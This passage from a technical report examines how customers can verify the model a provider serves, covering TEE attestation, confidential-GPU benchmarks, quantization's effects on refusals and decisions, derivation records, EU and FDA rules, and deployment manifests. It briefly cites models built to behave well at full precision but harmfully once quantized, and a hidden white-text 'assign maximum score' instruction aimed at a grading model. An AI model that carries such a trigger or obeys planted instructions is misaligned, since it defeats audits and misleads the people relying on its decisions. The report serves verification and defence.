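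Modelwrap protects only what the server reads from that disk. A program could pass every check and then download other weights from the internet, or convert the genuine ones to 4 bits as it loads them. The launch measurement also covers the program, so a verifier can rule this out, but only if they know what the measured program does.

A provider can also use Modelwrap with secret weights. It builds the disk image itself, and the root appears in the attestation report. Customers can then tell that the model hasn't changed, but they can't judge its quality from the root alone. In our example, the auditor would build the same image from the weights it examined and sign the root. If the insurer also wants to hide the weights from the hosting company, it can encrypt the disk and release the key only to a TEE that has passed attestation. NVIDIA publishes a reference design for a similar situation,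 in which a business runs a developer's secret model on machines the business controls.

### Running the audit itself in a TEE

So far, the auditor has needed the weights to compute or check the root. Schnabl and colleagues avoid this by moving the audit into a TEE. The provider loads its encrypted weights, and the auditor loads encrypted test questions and the code that marks the answers. The TEE runs the test and releases a single score, with a signed statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions. This keeps the weights hidden from the auditor and the questions hidden from the provider, which therefore can't train a model to answer them. The statement goes into a public log.

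When a customer later uses the model, another TEE loads the weights and stops if their hash differs from the one in the log. It returns each answer with a statement that ties together the model's hash, the audit score, the customer's prompt and the answer. Even if the insurer had submitted the claim for her, our customer could use this statement to check that the prompt contained her receipts and that the model was the audited one. But if the model's output is partly random, the insurer could run her claim ten times and show her only a run that ended in a denial. To prevent this, the TEE would have to limit each claim to one run or fix the random choices in advance.

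Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B in Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE. They tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and responses to toxic messages. The model ran on a CPU because Nitro Enclaves could not use a GPU. The GPU used for comparison ran the 16-bit version.

| | TEE | Same number of processor cores, no TEE | GPU, no TEE |
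|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

At these speeds, an audit of 100,000 tokens takes about 15 hours in the TEE and 8 minutes on the GPU. By the paper's prices, the audit costs about 48 times as much in the TEE as on the GPU. The paper reports a ratio of 21.7, but that is for a processor without a TEE. Most of the extra cost comes from running without a GPU. The TEE slows the model by only 10%, but it roughly doubles the cost because it needs a larger rented machine.

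Because the prototype could hold only a small model, the design lets a TEE quantize the provider's model and certify that the smaller copy came from the original. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the provider could then serve the original, relying on the copy's audit. But the certificate doesn't show that the two models behave alike. The team expected a version with GPUs to cost as little as five times as much as ordinary inference, and more recent measurements suggest that even this estimate was too high.

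### Speed on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper chips, the H100 and H200, and extended it in its Blackwell chips, including the B200 and B300. Several groups published speed tests in 2026, and many of them have a commercial interest. Yin and Wang (2026), who wrote *The Serialized Bridge*, work for Phala, and Asad and Grunseid (2026), who wrote *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, work for Confidential.ai. Both companies offer confidential computing, as do NVIDIA and Tinfoil (2026). Some of Schambach's colleagues work for the company whose software they tested. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), who wrote *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, work for Mozilla and its subsidiary Anonym.

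| Source | GPU | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 15% and 17% fewer tokens per second on two models |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | throughput overhead of 35 to 63%, lowest with large batches |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | 13 to 28% fewer tokens per second under heavy load, 1% under light load |
| NVIDIA | B300 | 1 to 7.5% fewer tokens per second |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 1 to 3% slower with tuned software, 30 to 40% with standard software |
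| Tinfoil | Blackwell | wait between tokens about 1% longer with adapted software, about 30% without, over 100% with few users |

Wang and colleagues report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference in speed by the slower speed. The losses are 15% and 17% when measured against normal speed, as in the table.

Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang measured large matrix multiplications on a B300 at 99.8% of normal speed. The delay comes from the encrypted link between the processor and the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that each handover of work to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test with vLLM, a step that normally took 4.51 milliseconds took 6.79 in confidential mode. The processor made about 185 handovers per step, which accounts for 2.2 of the extra 2.28 milliseconds.

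Software can reduce this slowdown by recording a sequence of operations and handing it over all at once. In a simplified test, that cut the time for a step from 2.41 times normal to 1.04 times. Changing a vLLM setting can also help. By default, vLLM tries to move data while the GPU is computing, but the encrypted link forces many of these transfers to wait for one another. When Yin and Wang turned this feature off on a B300, vLLM's speed rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, which recovered 57% of the loss from the 4,522 it reached without confidential mode.

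The 1% and 40% figures can both be right, because the lowest figures come from companies that tuned their software. A provider that installs standard programs should expect to lose more performance. Even a 40% loss is small compared with the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs, which take DeepProve a third of a second per token to generate for a model as small as GPT-2.

Loading a model is a bigger problem, because all the weights have to cross the encrypted link. A 120-billion-weight model took 287 seconds to load on Yin and Wang's B300 with the default software and 8.4 seconds with a loader designed for confidential mode. This matters most to a provider that often switches models. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, swapped models in and out of one H100 and found that throughput was 45 to 70% higher without confidential mode.

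### More than one GPU

Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that confidential GPUs had "no multi-GPU support", yet Asad and Grunseid ran models on eight B200s a year later. The accounts differ because they concern different generations of chip and different types of support.

Several GPUs can now work together in confidential mode, although the standard mode on Hopper covers only one. NVIDIA also developed Protected PCIe, which gives one customer all eight GPUs in a machine and became generally available with CUDA 12.8. It relies on nobody else sharing the connections between the GPUs, so a customer who needs only two must still take all eight. For Blackwell, NVIDIA's release notes for driver version 580 list only single-GPU support. With version 595, used in the 2026 tests, Blackwell GPUs could encrypt the connections between them, so the operator can divide a machine into groups of one,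 two, four or eight.

Encrypting those connections takes time, mostly while the model reads the prompt. With eight B200s and prompts of 1,024 tokens, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 14% for answers of 256 tokens and 1% for answers of 2,048. An insurer's model that reads a long file and writes a short decision would be at the high end of that range. A 140 GB model may avoid the loss because its weights fit on one B200, which has about 183 GB of usable memory.

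Yin and Wang point out that when a server uses several GPUs, a program on the host machine sets the routes between them, and attestation doesn't let the customer check which program this is or what routes it has set. She has to trust the operator for the routing, which she wouldn't have to do with a single GPU.

### What the verifier has to trust

The signature on an attestation report is cryptographic, but what it proves depends on several parties and on the machine itself. This qualifies the claim in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, which recommends TEEs over statistical tests, that TEEs provide "provable cryptographic guarantees of model integrity".

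A verifier must first trust the chip's manufacturer. If Intel or NVIDIA certified a key that was not inside a genuine chip, whoever held that key could sign a report for software that never ran. Someone who extracted a key from even one genuine chip could do the same until the manufacturer revoked it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that each verifier can rely on the one it trusts. But every TEE would then hold the weights and test questions, so breaking one would be enough to leak both.

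The firmware also has to be sound. When researchers find a flaw, the manufacturer releases an update, and verifiers must stop accepting reports from the old version. NVIDIA supplies the reference values for the GPU, so a match shows that the firmware is what NVIDIA released, but not whether it has flaws. Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot, which blocks unsigned start-up software, switched off, and they don't claim that their set-up was secure. Asad and Grunseid's study doesn't test security.

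A launch measurement is only a hash, so the app needs a trustworthy list of expected values to compare it with. If the insurer supplies both the server and the list, the customer learns only that the server matches the insurer's own list. Reproducible builds solve this for published software, because anyone can compile the source code, get exactly the same bytes and compute the expected hash. Someone also has to read the code, since a program can match its expected hash and still do the wrong thing. NVIDIA warns that its confidential containers do not protect against flaws in the application itself.

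The code should also give administrators no access to the running machine. Many companies manage their servers with a program called Kubernetes, and Schambach and colleagues point out that its administrators can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and act there with full privileges. An insurer could do this after the app's checks and load other weights without changing the launch measurement. *ENCLAVEX* limits the danger by also measuring the AI program when it starts and giving decryption keys only to that program, which adds about 0.015 seconds to an attestation. This protects secrets from the administrator, but a customer worried about swapped weights would want software that allows no logins at all.

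The remaining potential attacker is whoever houses the machine. Schnabl and colleagues rely on memory encryption to stop attackers with physical access to the hardware. But researchers have published physical attacks that defeat TEEs, and Intel and AMD have generally replied that their products are not designed to prevent such attacks. GPU memory may be another weak point. Asad and Grunseid describe it as encrypted, but Yin and Wang say the chip only blocks access to it, which would also explain why computation on the GPU runs at full speed.

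TEEs were designed mainly to protect a customer's data from the company that runs the machine. The insurer's customer needs protection from the insurer, which could own the machine and spend as long as it likes attacking it. She would be safer if the insurer rented the server from a large cloud company with no stake in her claim. The cloud company would have to confirm that it has the machine, because the attestation report doesn't include the chip's location.

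## When a quantized, recompiled or patched model is still the same model

Suppose the insurer converts its audited model to 8-bit numbers to halve the memory it needs. The bytes change, so the Merkle root changes, and the customer's app no longer sends her claim to the server. Whether the app should send it depends on what she and the auditor mean by "the same model".

### Three meanings of "same"

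Two models f and f′ can be the same in three senses:

- **Identical bits.** The weight files match byte for byte.
- **Identical function.** f(x) = f′(x) for every possible input x.
- **Similar behaviour.** On a stated range of inputs, the outputs of f and f′ differ by no more than a stated amount.

A hash checks only for identical bits, which is a stricter test than identical decisions. The toy model pays any claim that scores at least 190 points, so with weights of 97, 98 and 99, any two of the three facts are enough for a payment. If the insurer changes the 99 to 98, the hash changes, but all eight possible claims get the same decision. If it changes the 99 to 90, two of the eight decisions change from payment to refusal, both for customers who have a paid-up policy and only one of the two documents. If such customers make up 1% of claims, the original and changed models agree on the other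 99%, so an auditor who accepted 99% agreement would approve the changed model.

A network's stored bits can also change while its function stays exactly the same. Suppose a network computes two intermediate values, or hidden units, x₁ + 2x₂ and 3x₁ + x₂, and returns 5 times the first plus 7 times the second. For the input (1, 1), the units are 3 and 4 and the score is 15 + 28 = 43. If the developer stores the units in the opposite order and swaps the 5 and the 7 to match, the score is 28 + 15 = 43, and every other input also keeps its score. Ten hidden units have 3,628,800 possible orders, nearly all with different bytes and so different hashes. On a real server, adding the terms in a different order may still change the last digits of the score.

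Testing cannot confirm that two language models compute the same function, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten tokens. A verifier must either argue from the models' structure, as with the swapped units, or accept similar behaviour on a stated range of inputs. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* requires identical output probabilities, but only on prompts from a chosen distribution. Fingerprinting tools apply a still looser standard because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, they are meant to show where a model came from, even after fine-tuning.

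The number of changed weights is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour changes. In *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023), resetting one of LLaMA2-13B's 13 billion weights to its initial value raised the model's perplexity from 5.9 to 83,224. Disturbing the weight at the same position in another layer had no effect on the output. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set a few such "super weights" to zero in OLMo-1B, which raised its perplexity 3,663-fold. They measured no effect when they zeroed the largest weights in five other models, so a weight's size isn't a reliable guide to its importance either.

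The results for the larger OLMo-7B also show how much the choice of measure matters. Its perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A tolerance based on that accuracy would have greatly understated the damage to the model.

### What rounding does to a weight

A common way to convert weights to 8-bit integers (INT8) is to divide each weight by a scale and round the result to a whole number between −127 and 127. For the weights 0.50, −1.27 and 0.03, the largest magnitude is 1.27, so the scale is 1.27/127 = 0.01 and the weights become 50, −127 and 3. Multiplying by 0.01 recovers all three exactly.

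Most weights are not exact multiples of the scale. If the third weight were 0.034, dividing by 0.01 would give 3.4, which rounds to 3, and the model would calculate with 0.03. The rounding error can be as large as half the scale, which is 0.005 here. Since 0.030 and 0.034 both become 3, the original weights cannot be determined from the quantized file alone.

With 4 bits and whole numbers from −7 to 7, the scale is 1.27/7, or about 0.18. The 0.50 becomes 0.54 and the 0.03 becomes zero. One unusually large weight can cause small weights to round to zero even at 8 bits. If the −1.27 were −12.7, the scale would be 0.1 and the 0.03 would again become zero. Most methods therefore use a separate scale for each small group of weights.

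The original version of a model is sometimes the one with fewer bits per weight. According to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* (2025), Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking to work with 4-bit weights during the last stage of training, released it in INT4, and reported all its benchmark scores at that precision. A host that converts the model to 16 bits to suit its hardware is therefore running an altered copy.

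### Measured effects on behaviour

Eight-bit copies usually score about the same as their originals. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) tested five models with 7 to 8 billion weights on medical questions, and none lost more than 1.9% of its original multiple-choice score at 8 bits. However, in *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), 8-bit reasoning models did 3 to 7% worse on safety tests.

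An average can stay stable while many individual results change. Kaya (2026), *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their 8-bit copies on harmful requests, after forcing each reply to begin as if the model were complying. Only 8%, 35% and 7% of the copies' replies matched the original's token for token, and the judgement of whether a reply was harmful changed for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of the requests. The rate of harmful replies barely moved because the changes in each direction largely cancelled out.

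The same happens with models that make decisions. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) examines reward models, which choose the better of two answers. Converting one of them to 4 bits flipped 2.68% of its choices but lowered its accuracy by only 0.34 percentage points, so about 1.51% of the choices must have gone from right to wrong and 1.17% from wrong to right. A developer might reasonably ignore a loss of 0.34 points, but if the model were approving or denying customers, the offsetting changes would not help a customer whose approval became a denial.

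Flips are most likely when the original decision was close. Call the distance from the threshold the margin, m. Our customer's 197 points give her a margin of 7. If rounding adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ to the score, then

Pr[flip] = Φ(−|m|/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 16% at a margin of one σ and 2.3% at two. In *The Vulnerability Window*, between 88.9% and 100% of flips occurred within two σ in all 30 combinations of model and conversion method in the main test, and the formula somewhat overestimated the number of flips.

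The flip rate therefore depends on the inputs as well as the model. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) studied a model that returns decisions instead of text. The margin was below one for 4% of items like those the model was built for, and for 59% of items from public test sets. An auditor who measured the insurer's flip rate on easy claims would underestimate it for hard ones.

At 4 bits, the averages can change too, and good general scores don't rule out a change in safety behaviour. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, a measure of text quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods. In another family of formats, versions with 5 or more bits changed the refusal rate by at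 most 3 percentage points, as judged by an AI model.

Twagirayezu and Mitra found a similar split. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B lost at most 1.7% of its score on the multiple-choice tests but 17.8% of its refusals of harmful medical requests. Their most striking accuracy result was that BioMistral-7B lost 19.7% of its score on one exam. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the score fell from 21.3% to 17.1% on four-option questions, where guessing would score about 25%.

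Kaya's 4-bit results differed by model. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of prompts designed to get round its safety training, down from 45.0%, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. When Kaya forced the beginning of a harmful reply, Qwen2.5-3B continued it 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. The third model showed no significant change. An earlier comparison, *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025), also found mixed results at 4 bits, which depended on both the model and the quantization method.

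To find out why, Kaya shuffled the rounding errors, so that the weights changed by the same total amount in a different pattern. The average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the direction of the change in behaviour, so the cause was the particular set of rounding errors. Another 4-bit format changed neither of the two affected models. On this evidence, an auditor cannot approve "the 4-bit version" of a model, because different 4-bit versions can behave differently. However, the models had only 3 to 4 billion weights, and Kaya was the only human judge.

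The most reassuring figures come from a much larger model. Reflection, an AI developer, released its 501-billion-weight Beam in three formats, and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares them:

| | BF16 (16 bits) | FP8 (8 bits) | NVFP4 (4 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the weight files | 934 GiB | 469 GiB | about 274 GiB |
| Harmful requests refused or redirected | 88.9% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
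| Harmless requests answered | 81.5% | 81.6% | 82.1% |
| Average change over 22 benchmarks | — | +0.03 points | −0.45 points |

Reflection tested its own product. It kept some layers of the 4-bit copy at 16 bits, and it tried four conversion recipes and chose the one that kept predictions closest to the original's. These precautions may explain the good results as much as the model's size does. Even so, given the same text, the 4-bit copy's most likely next token differed from the original's about 3% of the time.

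### Derivation records

Since each copy can behave differently, a verifier needs to know exactly how the provider made it. A derivation record contains a commitment to the original weights W, the conversion program Q with all its settings, and a commitment to the result, Q(W). The auditor signs the commitment to W, so anyone who trusts that signature can use the record to trace the copy on the server back to W.

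If W is public, others can run Q themselves and compare hashes. This is easy for Beam's FP8 version, because the developer divided each row of weights by a scale computed from that row's largest value and rounded to the nearest available number. The 4-bit version is harder to rebuild. Reflection chose its scales by running 1,000 long recorded sessions through the model, which took about six hours on eight GPUs. The record would have to include a hash of those sessions, and small differences in the order of addition could lead someone else's run to choose slightly different scales. If Reflection publishes the scales, a verifier can check the rounding without repeating the calibration, although this doesn't confirm how Reflection chose them. This check also doesn't work for methods such as GPTQ, which adjust later weights to compensate for earlier rounding errors.

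If W is secret, the provider can prove the conversion in zero knowledge. For ordinary rounding with scale s, each original weight w and its integer q must satisfy

−s/2 ≤ w − s·q ≤ s/2

For the weight 0.034 and the integer 3, the difference is 0.034 − 0.03 = 0.004, which is within 0.005. If the insurer had stored a 4 instead, the difference would be −0.006 and the proof would fail. The proof must also cover the choice of s. Otherwise the insurer could set s to 100, round every weight to zero, and still satisfy the inequality. If s must be the largest magnitude divided by 127, the proof needs one multiplication and a few comparisons per weight. The provider makes this proof once per copy instead of once per answer. A TEE can instead do the conversion and certify it, as in Schnabl and colleagues' design.

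These methods establish where a copy came from but don't test how it behaves. Kaya and Kadadekar both cite work by Egashira and colleagues, who constructed models that behave well at full precision and badly after quantization. A dishonest developer could submit such a model for audit, publish a standard conversion program and produce a valid derivation record for the harmful quantized copy. The auditor has to test the copy itself to rule this out.

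### Kernels, adapters and patches

The same kind of record works for other changes. Recompiling a model translates its operations into new GPU programs, called kernels. The weights stay the same, so the record lists hashes of the source code and the compiled program, along with the compiler's version and settings. A new kernel usually changes only the order of addition, which alters results slightly, but Anthropic's top-k fault shows that some errors are far larger. Other settings can also alter behaviour without changing the weight file. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) examines refusals that flip when the server stores fewer bits for earlier tokens.

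For a LoRA update, or adapter, the record contains commitments to its two thin matrices and to the weights after the provider merges it into the original model. If the provider also quantizes the model, the record must also include the order of the two steps. Suppose the adapter raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.504. With a scale of 0.01, the merged weight rounds to the integer 50, the same as the original weight, so the adapter's change disappears. If the provider instead quantizes the original weights and keeps the adapter separate at 16 bits, the change survives. Merging and then rounding could therefore erase some or all of a safety improvement delivered as an adapter.

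Even a small adapter can change a model's performance substantially. Subramanian and colleagues trained one equal in size to 0.16% of OLMo-1B's weights, and it raised the model's accuracy on the science questions from 61% to 67%. Safety patches are meant to change behaviour, so an auditor cannot treat them as technical maintenance. *Q-resafe* (2025) proposes patching a quantized model to restore its safety, which produces another set of weights. The auditor should then check harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because a patched model may refuse more of both.

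These findings support different levels of checking for different changes:

| Change | Evidence of origin | Testing before the old approval applies |
|---|---|---|
| Reordered hidden units | rebuild or proof | a short comparison run |
| New kernels, same weights | reproducible build | comparison on stored inputs, new audit if results exceed the agreed tolerance |
| 8-bit conversion | rebuild or proof | safety tests and cases near the decision threshold |
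| 4-bit conversion | rebuild or proof | new audit of the exact copy |
| Adapter or other fine-tuning | commitments to each part | new audit of the combination |
| Urgent safety patch | commitments before and after | targeted tests first, new audit soon afterwards |

A change that fails its comparison test should move to a full audit, whatever its category.

### Legal tests for changed products

Regulators already have to decide when a changed product needs a new approval, and none of the three rules below depends on whether the bits are identical. Under the EU AI Act, a change to an AI system is a "substantial modification" if it is made after the system reaches the market, was not foreseen in the initial assessment, and either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after such a change. The law firm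 Arthur Cox reports that the EU agreed to move the deadline for most high-risk categories from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Under this test, a 4-bit conversion could be a substantial modification if it made the system too inaccurate to comply, but it might not be if the company had planned for the conversion in the initial assessment. A hash shows that the file changed, but somebody has to judge whether the change affects compliance.

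In the Act, a model's "provider" is the company that places it on the market, usually the one this report calls the developer. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, another company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Those duties then cover only the modification. The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, but it will base its enforcement on them.

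According to the law firm Freshfields, the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and a modification that exceeds the one-third threshold is presumed to do so. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

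This test works for deciding who must write the documentation, but compute is a poor measure of whether a model still behaves the same. Quantization needs hardly any compute. A copy whose refusal rate had dropped by 68 points would fall far below the compute threshold, and so would nearly every adapter.

The rule is looser still for the original developer. According to Mason Hayes & Curran, another law firm, a draft would have treated a developer's own modification above the same one-third threshold as a new model. The final version dropped this. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that anything the original developer does to the model after the start of its large training run, including fine-tuning, belongs to the same model's lifecycle. The weights, hash and much of the behaviour can therefore change while the model legally remains the same.

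The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices that use AI agree on changes with it in advance. A predetermined change control plan describes the intended changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their likely benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the results meet the agreed criteria.

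The insurer could similarly commit, before the audit, to one conversion program, a set of test claims that the auditor keeps secret, and a limit on how many decisions may change. This would prevent it from choosing a more convenient test after seeing the results. If the 8-bit copy passed, the auditor would sign its hash as well.

### Bit identity or tolerance

The argument for requiring identical bits is that nobody has to decide which differences matter. A provider can't dispute whether two hashes match. A tolerance, however, lets a provider choose among versions that behave differently. Kaya's shuffled errors, each as large as real 4-bit rounding errors, moved the models' behaviour by up to several points in either direction. An insurer could generate 100 slightly different 4-bit copies, keep those within the tolerance, and serve the one that denied the most claims. A plan that fixes the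 conversion program in advance would limit the insurer to one copy.

But if customers insisted on the original bits, providers would lose large savings. In one comparison at equal speed per user, Reflection's 4-bit copy produces six times as much text per GPU as the 16-bit original. Providers must also be able to fix a security fault in a kernel without waiting weeks for an audit. And customers will learn to ignore alarms if every harmless update sets one off.

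The two approaches can work together. The auditor uses a tolerance to decide whether to approve a new copy, and the customer's app accepts only the exact hashes that the auditor has approved. As with random audits of answers, the auditor would need to test about 3,000 random claims and find no changed decisions to be 95% confident that fewer than one decision in 1,000 has changed. Counting only approvals that became denials would be fairer to customers than using an overall average, in which mistakes in their favour offset mistakes against them.

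Since most flips happen close to the threshold, the insurer could also run the 8-bit copy on every claim and send the close ones to the original model. With a cut-off of two standard deviations of the rounding noise, our customer's claim, 7 points above the threshold, would go to the original if one standard deviation were at least 3.5 points.

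## Binding the software and settings around the weights

Approved weights can still produce a wrongful denial. If the insurer adds "Deny any claim without a police report" to the model's instructions, our customer loses her payout even though every hash of the weights still matches.

### One claim on its way through the service

Suppose a language model decides the insurer's claims, and our customer uploads a letter and her receipts. An input filter checks them first and may block or flag the request. A router then picks a server, and sometimes a model, such as a cheaper one for small claims. The service searches the insurer's files for relevant documents, such as her policy terms, and adds them to the request. If the request then exceeds the context limit, the most text the model can process at once, the software has to cut something, possibly the receipts.

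Next, the chat template joins the system prompt, the documents and her letter into one text, which the tokenizer splits into tokens. A small change at this step can have large effects. Moonshot repaired the template that had crippled Kimi K2's tool calls by editing a small configuration file, without changing the weights. The engineer who found the fault writes in vLLM's post that inspecting the final sequence of tokens is the only way to be certain what a model received. A provider can make that inspection possible later by including a hash of the sequence in the receipt.

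While the model runs, an adapter may modify the effect of its weights, and the compiler determines how the chip carries out the arithmetic. A reasoning budget caps how much reasoning text the model can generate before answering. Sampling code picks each token. If the model calls a tool, for example to check whether a customer's premium has arrived, the tool's reply is added to the text the model reads. An output filter may then block or replace the answer.

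### A manifest with one changed setting

A deployment manifest lists these parts. The provider hashes each file, writes short settings out in full, and then hashes the whole list. As with a list of tensors, each entry needs a name and a fixed place. Here are two versions for the insurer, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Entry | Version 7 | Version 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 5e1a | 5e1a |
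| Adapter | none | none |
| System prompt | c07b | c07b |
| Tokenizer and chat template | 91d4 | 91d4 |
| Serving program, compiler and sampling code | 2f68 | 2f68 |
| Input and output filters | a3ee | a3ee |
| Router rules | 77c0 | 77c0 |
| Tools and document collection | e512 | e512 |
| Context limit | 32,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
| Reasoning budget | 4,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
| Temperature | 0 | 1 |
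| **Hash of the list** | **b81f** | **04d9** |

Only the temperature differs, but our customer has reason to care. Suppose, as before, that the model gives "approve" a logit of 5.0, "deny" 4.6 and "refer" 2.0. At temperature 0, the software always picks "approve". At temperature 1, it picks each word with a probability proportional to e raised to its logit, so "deny" has a chance of

e^4.6 / (e^5.0 + e^4.6 + e^2.0) = 99.5 / 255.3 ≈ 39%

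The provider must then tie the hash of the list to the answers, either by including it in each signed receipt or by having a TEE include it in the attestation report. The auditor signs the version of the list it has approved, and the provider publishes every version in an append-only log before using it.

A manifest inside a receipt is still only the provider's claim about what it ran, but CommitLLM tests part of that claim. According to LambdaClass, an audit repeats the choice of tokens under the committed settings. It would therefore expose an insurer that declared temperature 0 but sampled at 1, provided the audit opened a token where the temperature changed the choice. The replay starts from the prompt in the receipt, so it doesn't check whether the insurer's search left out a helpful document or why the router chose that model.

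### Enforcing the list on a server

A TEE can block anything that isn't on the list. Microsoft's *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing* describes a service that runs models in TEEs, with a policy that names the containers (packaged programs) a server may start. The policy also fixes each container's start-up command, environment variables, attached storage and privileges. The server's attestation covers a hash of the policy, and software inside the TEE rejects any command that violates the policy, even one from a Kubernetes administrator. Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, also measures the runtime configuration at start-up and checks it against an approved policy.

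It is less clear whether Microsoft's policy covers the system prompt. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes the policy as specifying the approved model, runtime and system prompt versions, but Microsoft's own account doesn't mention system prompts. A container's hash would cover a prompt stored inside the container, but not one that another program sends with each request.

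Microsoft also makes an exception for some OpenAI models, whose inference code is proprietary. Outsiders may not be able to inspect that code, so Microsoft may rely on the TEE's limits on network and disk access to show that the code cannot leak data. This makes sense for privacy, the system's main purpose, but code with no network access can still sample badly or ignore half the prompt. *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign* (Russinovich, 2026) still lists confidential inferencing with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, as a preview.

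### A record for each decision

Bicakci's design is closer to what the insurer's customer needs. It concerns a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. The agency wants to keep the model and the scoring rubric secret, because applicants would otherwise write for the model instead of proposing better research. But a rejected applicant should be able to check whether the agency used the model and rubric it declared.

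When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a manifest with the hashes of the model, rubric, prompt template and runtime, and enters it in a public log. A TEE then measures what it loads, and an independent verifier compares the result with the manifest. For every proposal, the TEE signs a bundle that contains:

- hashes of the file the applicant submitted and of the cleaned text taken from it
- a hash of everything the model read, including the rubric
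- the scores and comments, with their own hash
- the TEE's measurement and attestation report
- a timestamp from a trusted service

An applicant could hide an instruction such as "assign maximum score" in white text, so the cleaning software removes hidden text. It also records anything suspicious, so an appeals board can see what it removed.

The cleaning happens outside the TEE, so the board has to repeat it to confirm that the software didn't remove too much. As in Schnabl and colleagues' design, the TEE would also have to limit the number of runs, or the agency could run the model repeatedly and log only the score it preferred. Bicakci acknowledges that an agency that maintains its own manifest has a conflict of interest, and would prefer that a regulator or another independent body hold it. Bicakci's design has no prototype, so its cost is unknown.

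### Public version logs

Microsoft can update the service at any time, as long as it logs the new version first. The service's key manager releases prompt decryption keys only to servers with a receipt from the log. Microsoft therefore cannot give one customer special software without leaving a public record, but it can make security repairs without waiting for every customer to review them.

Apple runs a log of this kind for Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the user's device encrypts each request only for servers whose attested software appears in the log. Nobody can remove an entry without detection. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of the entry or when the relevant update becomes available, whichever is sooner, so devices may trust a version before outsiders can examine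 it. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools researchers can use to check the log's consistency and download each release's software. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced the service's extension to Google's data centres. Apple promised to publish the software that runs there too, and it keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware, but it was still phasing in the full protections over the summer.

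Outsiders can read this log more easily than they can interpret it. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, point out that the builds aren't reproducible, so nobody can match published source code to the logged program. The programs also lack labels that would make them easier to read. To learn about the model, the researchers had to test its behaviour by sending more than 40,000 requests. They concluded that the model stayed the same during the tests.

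A log of software releases may also leave out settings that change while a server is running. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' published documents, recorded a new contents list for Apple's security guide that includes "runtime-configurable properties" and files distributed from the cloud. If any of these affect answers, two servers running the same logged release could answer differently. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) objects more broadly that the log limits silent replacement but doesn't prove what each program, setting or model does with a user's data.

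### Which check would have caught which failure

The failures at Anthropic and OpenAI show how much a manifest would have added. The table covers the case where every answer comes with evidence of the weights and manifest used to produce it.

| Failure | Weight commitment | Manifest | Behavioural test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude requests sent to long-context servers | only if those servers held different weights | yes, if it describes the individual server | with enough requests |
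| Thai or Chinese characters in Claude's answers | no | shows a new setting, not the fault | yes |
| Claude's most probable token missing | no | shows new sampling code, not the fault | yes, at the right batch size |
| Codex requests answered by GPT-5.2 | yes | yes | only from an affected account |

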